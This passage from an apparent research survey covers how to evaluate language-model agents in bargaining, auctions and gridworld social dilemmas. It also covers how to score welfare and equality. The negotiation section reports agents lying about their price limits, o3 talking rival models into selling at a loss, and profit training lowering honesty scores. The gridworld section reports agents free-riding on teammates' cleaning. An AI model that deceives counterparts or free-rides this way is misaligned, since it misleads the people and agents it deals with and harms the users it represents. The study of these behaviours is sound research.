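*bid* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12  *ask* = 2*c*/3 + 1/4

The seller's asks are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises its bid *b* slightly, it wins a few more trades worth *v* − *b* each, but it also pays half the increase on every trade it was already winning, where the ask is between 1/4 and *b*. The buyer has no reason to change its bid when these two effects balance, which happens when *v* − *b* = (*b* − 1/4)/2. Solving for *b* gives the formula above. The seller's formula follows in the same way.

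The bid reaches the ask only if 2*v*/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2*c*/3 + 1/4, which simplifies to *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 bids 0.48 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 asks 0.52, so they miss out on a gain of 0.2. The difference *d* = *v* − *c* has density 1 − *d* for positive *d*. The expected gain from all worthwhile trades is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. For the trades that take place, the integral starts at 1/4 and equals 9/64, or about 84% of the possible gain. Only 56% of the worthwhile trades take place, but the ones that fail have the smallest gains.

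Agents do better than this if both submit their true values, because every worthwhile trade then happens and the pair gets the full 1/6. But truthfulness isn't stable, because a buyer facing a truthful seller does best by bidding two thirds of its value.

| Buyer | Seller | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected gain | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Truthful | 0.083 | 0.083 | 100% |
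| Bids two thirds of its value | Truthful | 0.111 | 0.037 | 89% |
| Linear equilibrium | Linear equilibrium | 0.070 | 0.070 | 84% |

Honesty here resembles contributing to a public good, since both agents gain if both are honest, but each does better by being dishonest while the other is honest. 100% of the possible gains from trade is therefore the wrong benchmark for strategic agents. A pair that realises 84% may have bargained without a mistake, while one that realises 95% has been more honest than self-interest supports. That extra honesty benefits the two users together, but it puts either user at risk if the other switches to a harder bargainer.

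The 84% is a ceiling for this uniform case because Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no procedure lets strategic agents do better on average than the linear equilibrium. Agents may do worse, since the auction has many equilibria, including one in which the buyer always bids 0, the seller always asks 1 and nothing is ever sold.

The ceiling differs between environments, so the evaluator has to work it out for each one. In the rice example, the theorem doesn't apply because the buyers' and sellers' ranges don't overlap. A price of $2.10 suits every possible buyer and seller, so strategic agents can complete all trades. Liang and Xu computed the equilibrium for their supply-chain game. It yields practically the whole surplus and takes an average of 1.25 rounds, which leaves 96.4% after discounting.

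Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining task is the uniform case scaled to a range of 80, so a deal requires a gap of at least 20. A third of their pairs are "thin", with gaps of at most 15. If agents know only their own numbers and believe the stated distribution, none of these pairs trade in the equilibrium with the highest expected gains, so their failure to reach a deal would not be evidence of incompetence.

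### Measuring a trade

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Deal rate | Among pairs with a positive surplus, the share that agree |
| Loss-making deals | Negotiations that end at a price above the buyer's value or below the seller's cost |
| Share of surplus realised | Total surplus from completed deals, divided by the total available |
| Division | Each side's gain as a share of the surplus in a completed deal |
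| Honesty | How well an agent's claims about its own value match the truth |
| Credulity | How readily an agent accepts claims that it cannot check |

The average price among completed deals is easy to compute but misleading when hard negotiations end without a deal. For example, two sellers with a cost of 50 might each meet the same four buyers.

| Buyer's value | Price seller A gets | Price seller B gets |
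|---|---|---|
| 90 | 70 | 70 |
| 80 | 65 | 65 |
| 60 | 55 | no deal |
| 54 | 52 | no deal |
| **Average price** | **60.5** | **67.5** |
| **Seller's total gain** | **42** | **35** |

Seller B never gets a better price than seller A from the same buyer. Its average price is higher only because it failed to close deals with the two buyers who had little to spend. A seller's share of the surplus per completed deal can mislead in the same way.

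Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to negotiate, first by having it imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. When the model sold to GPT-4.1, imitation raised its share of the surplus in each deal from 39.4% to somewhere between 51% and 68%, but its deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. Multiplying share by deal rate, as in the study's ranking of models, gives 38% before imitation and at most 34% after.

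They then trained the model further by reinforcement learning. The deal rate rose to 99.0%, but the share per deal fell back to 40.2%. The share fell because the payoff component of the reward was zero both for walking away and for accepting a loss, so the model had reason to close deals but little reason to refuse bad ones. This led the smaller Qwen3-8B to sell at a loss more often. In negotiations with o3-mini where the pair had nothing to gain from trade, it did so 4% of the time before any training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

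Those pairs were also the most revealing part of the study's main experiment, a tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025 or earlier. Each model made losing deals less than 1% of the time when a profitable price existed. When none existed, o3 as a buyer talked GPT-4.1 into selling at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, and almost never lost money itself.

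Agents may accept loss-making deals more because they miscalculate than because they give in too easily. Liang and Xu told all their agents to refuse negative profits. The three strongest models never accepted a loss in self-play, but 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's ended in one. Buyers lost money more often than sellers (5.1% against 1.4%), plausibly because a buyer has to estimate sales under uncertain demand, while a seller only has to cover its cost. The two weak models were also the oldest and the only ones without a reasoning mode, so the study can't show which of these differences matters.

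Some designs block deals that would leave an agent with a loss. In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept such a deal 13 times in 270 negotiations, and the program blocked every attempt. In 11 of the 13, the model recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation. Evaluators who block such deals should still report the attempts, because otherwise these errors look like ordinary failures to agree.

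Delay can matter as much as the terms of a deal. Liang and Xu's agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and realised 95.4% of the surplus, but they took 2.98 rounds on average. Discounting for that delay reduced the share to 66.2%. Qwen3-Max had the largest drop, from 98.7% to 50.8%. The undiscounted figures are more relevant to a company that loses nothing from an extra round.

### Role, order and information

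An agent's share of the surplus depends heavily on whether it buys or sells. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the seller always posted the first price, and sellers took most of the surplus in nearly every pairing. o3 kept 77.0% as a seller and 47.2% as a buyer. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while other models opened at about twice theirs, but it then made larger concessions and so still closed 95.6% of its sales. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and had both the smallest share (24.3%) and the lowest deal rate (86.4%). Every model's prompt included advice to open aggressively and pace its concessions, so the ranking partly reflects how well each model followed the given strategy.

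The order of moves can largely determine how buyer and seller split the surplus. When Erdogan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 agents full information and two messages, sellers took 97.3% of the surplus if they moved first and 0.4% if they moved second. With six messages, the figures were 74.5% and 32.6%, though Grok 4.7 sellers who moved first still took 98.7%. An evaluator who always lets the seller move first can't separate the seller's bargaining skill from the advantage of moving first.

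Self-play results are also hard to interpret, because a model that concedes too much as a seller looks like a strong buyer when it trades with itself. In Liang and Xu's study, Qwen3-Max buyers captured 91.4% of the surplus from Qwen3-Max sellers but 61.2% from Gemini-3-Pro sellers. As a seller to Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max kept only 21.0%, so its high self-play figure as a buyer came largely from its weakness as a seller. The discount factors in the prompt affected how pairs split the surplus more than the choice of model did. Among the factors varied in self-play, they accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the split.

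Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that, in all five models they tested, each playing itself, the side that knew only its own number took most of the surplus from the side that knew both. Theory predicts the opposite. When only the seller was informed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyers got 70% of the surplus and sellers 29%, with the rest lost to failed deals. When only the buyer was informed, sellers got 68%. The more plausible of the paper's two explanations is that the uninformed side opens with an extreme offer and the informed side concedes towards it. The paper also suggests that uninformed agents are credulous and make the concessions, but that can't explain why they came out ahead.

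The finding covers only ten groceries worth at most $5 each, with 80 negotiations per model and condition. It is still a reason not to assume that an information advantage is a bargaining advantage.

### Honesty and credulity

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read each conversation alongside both true values and score honesty from 0 (outright lies about the agent's limit) through 2 (withholds information without misleading) to 4 (helps the other side even against its own interest). Agents that knew both values averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, so according to this judge, the typical informed agent made misleading claims but did not lie outright. The judge rated the uninformed agents mildly credulous, between 2.25 and 2.69 on a similar scale.

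There are several reasons to distrust these scores. GPT-5.2, the judge, was also one of the contestants. The scale mixes honesty with generosity, since an agent that tells the whole truth but bargains hard can't score 4. And the judge sometimes seems to have scored the price rather than the message. In one example, a trained seller wrote that it wanted "a fair price that benefits both parties" and asked $7.00 for salt that the buyer valued at $6.17. The seller said nothing about its own limit, but the judge gave it 0. The untrained model sent a similar message with a lower price and scored 2.

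This matters for the study's main warning, that training agents for profit makes them dishonest. Training Qwen3-8B as a seller raised prices by 35% to 47% of the surplus, depending on the method, and lowered its honesty score by 0.44 to 0.72. With one method the average price exceeded the buyer's value, so buyers lost money. That harm is clear from the prices alone. But if the judge penalises high prices, the drop in honesty may partly reflect the same price increase. Miceli-Barone and colleagues themselves observe that the trained agents' language stayed bland while their offers became extreme.

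An evaluator can check some claims against the agents' known private values. For example, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller said it couldn't go below $2.30 for a loaf of bread when its limit was $1.32. A program can flag a false claim like this without anyone having to judge fairness. Promises need a different test because their truth depends on what the agent does later. Hints and evasions still require a judge, and comparing its ratings with a sample of human ratings would show how far to trust it.

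Counting lies doesn't show whether they influence the other agent. Erdogan and colleagues describe a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 that told a GPT-5.1 buyer that 25 was below its cost, though it had calculated in its private reasoning that it would make a profit of 2.6 at that price. The buyer, whose value was 26.6, reasoned that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above 25. It raised its offer to 26, the seller refused, and both got nothing. They caution that one conversation can't establish that the seller persuaded the buyer or intended to deceive it. A researcher could test persuasion directly by replaying the negotiation many times from the seller's message, with and without the false claim, and comparing the buyer's next offers.

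### From single trades to a market

Good results in every negotiation don't guarantee a good result for the market. Suppose a seller with a cost of 50 meets a buyer who values the item at 60, and they agree on 55. The deal rate is 100%, nobody lied and the split is even. But if another buyer valued the item at 90, the trade produced a surplus of 10 when 40 was possible.

Erdogan and colleagues tested matching and pricing together in auctions with three buyers and three sellers. Each agent submits one price, without any conversation. The program ranks the bids from highest to lowest and the asks from lowest to highest, then pairs them in order. Each pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices, until the program reaches a pair whose bid is below the ask. All agents in a market were copies of one model.

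| Model | Gains realised when agents know the ranking of values and costs | Gains realised when agents know the exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |

Nine of the ten models did worse with exact figures. The rankings still paired the right buyers with the right sellers, and those pairs could have realised more than 99% of the possible gains. The trades failed because sellers asked for more and buyers usually offered less, so bids fell below asking prices. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem can't explain this, because nothing was hidden. Two agents that know they have a surplus of 40 can divide it in many ways, but if each claims 25 in a single simultaneous offer, they get nothing. Conversation may help them settle on one split. Exact figures improved the results of seven of the ten models in the single-item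 bargaining with six messages, although that score also rewards an even split.

In a chain of trades, each negotiation sets the terms of the next. The prices cancel out, so the market's total gain is the final user's value minus the first seller's cost. The item reaches the final user only if every trade closes. If each of four successive trades closes 90% of the time, only 66% of items reach the final user.

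Errors can also pass down the chain. Suppose a maker with a cost of 40 sells to a reseller, whose customer would pay 70. If the reseller pays 50, both sales can go through. But if the maker falsely claims a cost of 60 and gets 65, a reseller instructed to earn at least 10 on each item must charge at least 75. The customer then doesn't buy, even though the maker's agent got a high price and the reseller's agent followed its instructions. The four studies test single negotiations and one-shot auctions, so they can't show how often LLM agents would cause this kind of failure.

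## The case for gridworlds and other spatial environments

In a public goods game or a negotiation, an evaluator can point to the decisions that matter, such as a contribution or an accepted offer. In a spatial environment, cooperation takes many steps, and no single step shows whether an agent is cooperating. In Clean Up, for example, an agent has to clean the river for long enough to make a difference and judge when to go back for food. It sees only the squares around it, so it may not know whether anyone else is cleaning. If three others are already cleaning, it may help the group more by picking fruit.

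The main argument for spatial environments is that they can leave agents to work out for themselves how their choices affect others, whereas the prompt of a simple game explains this. Groups can also fail on a map even when every member is willing to cooperate. Two agents may both fetch wood while nobody fetches stone, or they may arrive three time steps apart at a job that needs both at once.

### Sequential social dilemmas

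A sequential social dilemma is a social dilemma in which "cooperate" and "defect" are ways of behaving over a whole run instead of single choices. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, give formal conditions for one. Take a group of *N* agents. Write *C*(*x*) for the average total reward of a cooperator when *x* of the other agents cooperate, and *D*(*x*) for that of a defector in the same position. The game is a dilemma if

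- *C*(*N* − 1) > *D*(0), so all do better when everyone cooperates than when nobody does;
- *C*(*N* − 1) > *C*(0), so a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors;
- *D*(*x*) > *C*(*x*) when few others cooperate ("fear"), when most others do ("greed"), or in both cases.

A plot of the two curves against *x* is called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. For the four-player public goods game with an endowment of 20 and a multiplier of 1.6, both curves can be calculated from the payoff formula. If agents give everything or nothing, *C*(*x*) = 8(*x* + 1) and *D*(*x*) = 20 + 8*x*, so the lines are parallel and defection is always 12 higher. In a gridworld, rewards also depend on how well the agents walk, aim and find things, so the evaluator has to estimate both curves by running groups with different numbers of cooperators.

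The two standard maps are Clean Up and Commons Harvest. In Clean Up, a dirty river stops the apples from growing. Cleaning it always takes time, and some versions also deduct points. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) uses a version that deducts one point, the value of an apple, for each shot of the cleaning beam. In Commons Harvest, eaten apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch eaten bare never recovers. Agents can also fire a beam that puts another agent out of play for a few steps. A group can use it to stop an agent from overeating, but a greedy agent can also use it to drive off rivals.

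Guo and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams for their own versions of both maps, OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest. GPT-6-Luna played all five agents. The researchers told between zero and five of them to care about the whole group, and the rest to care only about their own score. In OpenHarvest, an agent scored higher by defecting, however many others cooperated. In OpenCleanup, an agent scored higher by defecting when the other four cooperated, but higher by cooperating when the other four defected, because apples grow only if someone cleans. A selfish agent should clean if no one else does, so an agent that cleans isn't necessarily generous.

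These diagrams are based on one model, with three runs for each mix of agents. A less skilled model might earn so little from cleaning that it would face a different problem on the same map, or no problem at all. Evaluators should therefore redraw the diagrams for the models they test.

### Design choices that language models force

Reinforcement learning agents take arrays of numbers or pixels as input and can run for millions of steps, whereas a language model usually needs text and takes far longer over each step.

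*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial that presented the map as a matrix of symbols, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble reasoning about positions in it. The researchers switched to sentences with coordinates and passed on only the ten nearest observations. With coordinates, the model doesn't have to read a grid, but a cut-off like this can leave out an agent that is stripping the next tree. Guo and colleagues supply both a text grid of 11 by 11 squares and lists of coordinates. An image would test the model's ability to interpret images as well as its cooperation.

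Text can also reveal the social problem to the agents. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi et al., 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival game in which three agents gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The prompt explains how joint tasks work, and each observation states, for example, that a nearby tree needs three agents to act at the same moment. When the researchers withheld this information but kept the other rules, Gemma-4-31B's share of the available coordination reward fell from 8.8% to 0.7%. ALEM therefore measures how well agents carry out joint tasks they have been told about, which is easier than noticing the tasks unaided.

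The designer also chooses the size of an action. Agents in ALEM and OpenSocialJax move one square at a time. In *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on an online role-playing game, agents have 13 tools, and one call to the attack tool finds the way to the target, fights it and collects the loot. With large actions, the score reflects little navigation. It also reflects less coordination, because an agent in the middle of a long command can't give way, or turn back when it sees that another agent has reached the river first.

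Timing raises a similar problem. ALEM agents all act in the same step, which some tasks require. AgentWorld agents take turns, and each one sees the result of the previous action before choosing its own. Turn-taking fixes the order of play but removes collisions. Mosquera and colleagues let trained bots make one move for every two by the language-model agents, and a different ratio could have changed who reached the apples first.

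Message channels range from none in OpenSocialJax to a broadcast of up to 400 characters that agents in ALEM can send with every action. In AgentWorld, chatting uses up actions, and chat took up 26% of GPT-5 Mini's actions in the tasks it failed. If messages don't use up actions, a test may overstate how well agents will perform where talking takes time. Without a channel, agents have to coordinate by watching each other, and failing at that is weak evidence that they would fail if they could talk.

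In both ALEM and OpenSocialJax, an agent stands still if its reply contains no legal action, though in ALEM it first gets further attempts. The effect on the result depends on the map. An agent that stands still in Clean Up cleans nothing and looks like a free-rider, while in Commons Harvest it eats nothing and looks restrained. The problem can be large. ALEM's parser succeeded more than 98% of the time for eleven of the thirteen models that Tessera and colleagues tested, but only 61% to 64% of the time for Gemma-4-26B.

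Memory matters more in these environments than in a short game because a favour and its return may be hundreds of steps apart. An ALEM run can last 10,000 steps, but the prompt contains only the last eight observations and actions, along with recent messages and the agent's own notes. An agent that didn't write down who helped it can't repay the help later. In OpenSocialJax, the software records every rule the agent has discovered and what it saw others do, so the agent relies less on its own notes.

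All this makes runs expensive. One OpenSocialJax run with five agents, five trials and up to 400 steps per trial can take 10,000 model calls, compared with 40 for a ten-round public goods game with four agents. Guo and colleagues ran each model three times on each map. Tessera and colleagues ran open-weight models 20 times at each difficulty, but ran GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only ten times because of the cost. An evaluator on a limited budget has to accept fewer runs, shorter runs or weaker models.

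### Unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot's main contribution was a way to test agents with partners they have not trained with. The evaluator takes a map (the "substrate") and fills some of the player slots with a fixed set of trained agents (the "background population"). The agents under test (the "focal population") fill the remaining slots, and their average reward is the score. A language model hasn't trained on the map with anyone, but the method still shows whether it copes with partners that don't behave like copies of itself.

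In 2024, Mosquera and colleagues tested language-model agents in Commons Harvest, with GPT-4 choosing the actions and GPT-3.5 handling most other tasks, such as planning. They ran each scenario ten times. In groups of three language-model agents, those with no assigned personality earned the most, agents told to be selfish came next, and agents told to be cooperative earned the least. The cooperative agents seldom used the beam, even though it was the only way to stop someone from stripping a tree, apparently because they took "cooperative" to mean "peaceful". All the groups were about equally likely to approach the last apple on a tree, so the instructions changed how agents treated each other more than how carefully they conserved the apples.

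Two language-model agents earned less on average than two Melting Pot bots trained to harvest greedily and attack, although at least one agent beat a bot in half the runs. In another scenario, the researchers told the agents that one of them, Pedro, was selfish, and the other two then directed 86% of their attacks at him. Both language models are long out of date, so the trial's design lessons are now more useful than its scores.

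### ALEM and AgentWorld: can willing partners work together?

ALEM and AgentWorld mostly test whether agents with a common goal can achieve it, not how they handle conflicts of interest. ALEM has 93 achievements, and the team scores once for each, whichever member unlocks it. Base achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, don't require joint action. Coordination achievements require several agents to act on one target in the same step, or one agent to finish within a few steps what another began. Each agent has a speciality, and at the hardest setting, agents without that speciality succeed at its tasks only 10% of the time. The scores below are for that setting, as percentages of the maximum in each category.

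| Team of three | Base tasks | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, one billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Three people, one session | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

The average score of about 6% is less poor than it sounds, because the maximum includes every achievement on nine levels. The three people tested, all study co-authors, reached 22% in a session of at most two hours. Eleven of the thirteen models were also open-weight, and some were small. Gemini came close to the people on coordination, though a single human session allows only a rough comparison.

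GPT-5.4 had the second-highest base score at every difficulty, but nine of the other twelve models scored higher on coordination at the hardest setting. It also made more trades with its teammates than any other model, so an evaluator who counted helpful acts would have ranked it near the top.

Tessera and colleagues then removed parts of the software around two of the models.

| Hardest setting | Gemini 3.1 Pro: coordination | Gemini 3.1 Pro: base | Gemma-4-31B: coordination | Gemma-4-31B: base |
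|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| No private notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Reasoning at minimum (Gemini) or off (Gemma) | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Removing messages mainly hurt coordination, which makes sense because three agents have to act in the same step. Reducing reasoning hurt both scores, so it's harder to say that reasoning helps teamwork specifically. The notes seem to have mattered for Gemini because it used them for planning. Ordered plans appeared in 69% of its entries, compared with 33% of Gemma's. Gemma's entries more often repeated what the next observation would show anyway. This explanation fits the scores, but it rests on a comparison of two models.

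AgentWorld has 100 tasks for teams of 3 to 20 agents, with limits of 25 to 55 rounds. In one task, eight agents in three regions have to gather wood and ore, bring them together and forge a pickaxe. A program checks whether the team succeeded. Gemini 3 Flash solved 52% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20%.

Shu and colleagues also trace back from each success to find the actions that contributed to it, using another language model as the judge. The average share of contributing actions was 32% for Gemini 3 Flash, which they interpret as more than two thirds of its actions being wasted. But that average counts every failed task as zero. In the tasks Gemini solved, 61% of the actions contributed.

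Communication mattered here too. Without it, Gemini's success rate fell to 22.9%. Giving teams a shared plan written by people didn't make up for the loss of messages, and they succeeded 17.6% of the time. Shu and colleagues suggest that a fixed plan leaves agents stuck when they can't find out that a teammate has fallen behind. Letting one agent read all messages and direct the team raised success to 60%. Most of these percentages are consistent with 35 tasks, the size of a subset used elsewhere in the study. Ordinary teams solved 19 tasks in that subset, so the gain from central direction may be just two tasks.

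### OpenSocialJax: will they keep it up?

OpenSocialJax restores the conflict of interest and hides some of the rules. In OpenCleanup, agents have to discover which ordered pairs of tools work on which kinds of waste, and there are more than 57 million possible sets of rules. In OpenHarvest, an apple's value depends on its colour and ripeness, and this relationship changes between runs. Hiding these rules makes it harder for a model to repeat a strategy for a game in its training data. The map and rules stay the same for five trials, and agents carry notes from one trial to the next, so an evaluator can see how experience affects cooperation.

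Guo and colleagues tested eight models in teams of five copies. To measure how evenly a team shared the cleaning, they computed an effective number of cleaners, 1/Σ*s*ᵢ², where *s*ᵢ is agent *i*'s share of the cleaning. It equals 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does all the cleaning. The number fell over the trials for nearly every model. A fall could mean sensible specialisation, so they also looked at total cleaning. It stayed high in teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and also earned less, which looks like free-riding. One GPT-6-Luna agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting".

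In OpenHarvest, every team ate all the apples in its orchard before the end of the trial. Claude's orchards lasted longest, and its agents earned 13.5 points each, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the rest. Restraint explains only part of that lead, and much of it came from skill at harvesting. Dividing each score by the average value of the apples picked suggests that Claude's agents ate about 16 apples each and the others about 14. Claude's agents also picked apples when they were worth more, 0.84 points on average compared with 0.61 to 0.73 for the other teams. The two effects aren't fully separate, since an apple left to ripen also helps its neighbours grow back.

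Guo and colleagues also put five different models together on the same map. In OpenCleanup, Claude kept cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen nearly stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude earned far less than it had among its own copies. In OpenHarvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard died as early as it did for the other models' teams. Claude wrote in one of its notes, "Apples held back mostly go to others". A single agent can clean the river for all five, but it can't keep the orchard alive while the other four strip it. The results demonstrate well that the type of dilemma matters, but with three runs per map they are a weak basis for ranking the models.

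### When one program plays every agent

A model can also write a program that plays the game, as in Willis and colleagues' work. Gallego has a language model write a Python function, run it on the map, read the results and improve it. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrites the prompts, feedback and helper code that the first model works with. On Clean Up with ten agents, these rewrites raised the group's total reward per step from 1.93 to about 3.2 when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs, and from 0.86 to about 3.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

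Gallego also set the goal of maximising the worst-off agent's reward. The resulting programs made agents take turns cleaning according to the clock. With Gemini, the worst-off agent's total reward rose from below −80 to 290, while the group's total reward was only about 1% lower than with the programs written to maximise it.

The same program controls all ten agents and has access to the whole map, so this result doesn't solve the dilemma. As Gallego points out, no agent can decide to stop cleaning for its own benefit, which leaves only a scheduling problem. The cleaning rota shows what is possible on the map and what a model can design when it controls every agent, but it doesn't show that ten agents with different owners would stick to the rota.

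The same caution applies to Gathering, the other map in the study. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), an earlier paper on this method, reports that apples in Gathering return every 25 steps whatever the agents do, and that two hits from a beam remove a rival for 25 steps. An agent can gain by shooting rivals and taking their apples, but a program that controls both sides gains nothing from this. Willis and colleagues keep the dilemma by having models write separate cooperative and selfish strategies, which then play in the same group.

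### Poor navigation or poor cooperation

A team may score badly in a spatial environment simply because its members navigate poorly. ALEM partly addresses this problem by scoring coordination separately from other skills. GPT-5.4 navigated, gathered materials and made tools better than nearly every other model, so weakness in those skills can't explain its low coordination score. In AgentWorld, tools handle navigation for the agent, yet the four models solved an average of only 12% of the tasks in the coordination category.

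The separate scores are less useful when a team does badly on both, as most of ALEM's teams did. Joint tasks also require navigation, because the agents have to reach different sides of one target and face it in the same step. Some joint tasks need a lot of base work first, such as gathering ten pieces of wood and five of stone for a shelter.

Agents that spend more time on joint tasks also have less time for base tasks. When Tessera and colleagues gave Gemma-4-31B the rules and cues for joint tasks, its coordination score rose by 8.1 points and its base score fell from 10.1% to 7.3%, presumably because it spent less time on base tasks, not because it became worse at them. GPT-5.4's high base score and low coordination score might likewise partly reflect how it divided its time. A direct test of whether navigation limits coordination would be to give ALEM's agents a command that walks them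 to any square they name. If coordination scores rose sharply, navigation was the obstacle. If they barely changed, the agents' difficulty was in agreeing on who should do what, and when.

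## How to measure a collective outcome and compare it across environments

A public goods game gives a contribution rate, a trading environment a share of the surplus, and a gridworld such as ALEM separate scores for base tasks and coordination. A developer who tests a model in all three can't tell from these figures where its groups do worst. To make results comparable, Willis and colleagues convert the group's total payoff to a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the game, group size or number of rounds. Gallego instead reports efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace (how many agents are in play rather than knocked out by a beam), because a group can improve on one and get worse on another. *ToMPO* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also reports separate scores: how well agents follow the rules, how close each comes to its own best choice, and how close the group comes to the best total.

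### What has to match before the scores do

A gap between two scores reflects the models only if the rest of the set-up is the same. The obvious things to check are the model's version and settings, such as reasoning effort, which Willis and colleagues set low to save money. The number of answers behind each action also matters. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, asked each question five times and used the most common answer, which makes an agent more consistent than using a single answer from the same model.

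Memory is harder to equalise across environments because the same allowance covers a different share of each run. Eight remembered steps cover most of a ten-round game but less than a thousandth of a full ALEM run. Message allowances matter at least as much, since ALEM's coordination scores fell without messages.

The goal given to the agents can determine the result by itself. Shi and colleagues tell the agent to maximise its own payout. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, ask each of 225 agents to choose which of nine city blocks to live in, considering both its own utility and the whole system's. A model that acts selfishly in the first study and altruistically in the second may simply be following instructions both times.

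Finally, evaluators need reference policies, which are scripted behaviours run in the same environment to show how good a score is. Three are usually enough: acting at random, acting selfishly, and acting in the best possible way for the group. In the city model, residents are happiest in a half-full block, so the best arrangement puts 25 agents in each block and gives everyone a utility of 1. Placing the 225 agents at random, with every block equally likely, already gives an average utility of about 0.90. Without that baseline, an evaluator couldn't tell that a model whose agents reach 0.92 has done only slightly better than random placement.

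### The common measures in one small group

Write *x*ᵢ for agent *i*'s total payoff over a run, *N* for the number of agents and *W* for the sum of all payoffs.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Total welfare | *W* = Σ*x*ᵢ |
| Welfare efficiency | (*W* − lowest possible *W*) / (highest possible *W* − lowest possible *W*) |
| Gini coefficient | ΣᵢΣⱼ\|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ\| / (2*NW*); 0 means equal payoffs, and Gallego's equality score is 1 minus this |
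| Worst-off payoff | The smallest *x*ᵢ |
| Sustainability (Gallego's version) | The average time step at which an agent collects reward, averaged over agents; later is better |
| Time to collapse | The round in which the shared resource runs out for good |
| Cooperation rate | Cooperative choices as a share of all choices |

Suppose four agents share a lake that holds at most 40 fish. In each of five rounds, each agent takes 0, 5 or 10 fish, and the remaining fish then double, up to 40. The best possible total catch is 120. The group reaches it by taking 5 each for four rounds, which lets the lake refill every time, and 10 each in the last. The worst is 0, when nobody fishes. An agent's catch of 5 or less in a round counts as cooperative.

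| | Run A: everyone takes 5 every round | Run B: two agents take 10 every round, two take nothing | Run C: everyone takes 10 in round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Total welfare | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Welfare efficiency | 83% | 83% | 33% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Worst-off payoff | 25 | 0 | 10 |
| Average round of catch | 3 | 3 for two agents, undefined for the others | 1 |
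| Time to collapse | None by round 5 | None by round 5 | Round 1 |
| Cooperation rate | 100% | 50% | 0% |

Runs A and B have the same total and leave the lake in the same condition, but in run B half the group gets nothing. Only per-agent measures show this difference. The sustainability formula is undefined for run B because an agent that never catches anything has no average catch time, so the evaluator has to choose a rule for such agents and publish it.

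The same pattern appears in Gallego's Clean Up programs, which were written to maximise either the group's total reward or the worst-off agent's reward. Each row below is an average of two runs.

| Model and goal | Average reward per agent | Equality | Worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, group total | 320 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, worst-off agent | 316 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, group total | 312 | 0.66 | −196 |
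| Claude Sonnet 4.6, worst-off agent | 257 | 0.91 | 179 |

Gemini's two programs produce nearly the same total, but under one of them an agent spends the run cleaning and finishes more than 500 points below the average.

The Gini coefficient is meant for payoffs that are never negative, but agents in this version of Clean Up lose points for cleaning. Two agents with payoffs of 3 and −2 have a Gini of 2.5, so their equality score is −1.5. Two agents with payoffs of 1 and −3 have a negative total, which gives them an equality score of 2, better than perfect equality. Some of Gallego's comparison runs have negative equality scores. In another, all the agents cleaned and none ate, so the group lost 2.87 points per step, but equality was a perfect 1.00.

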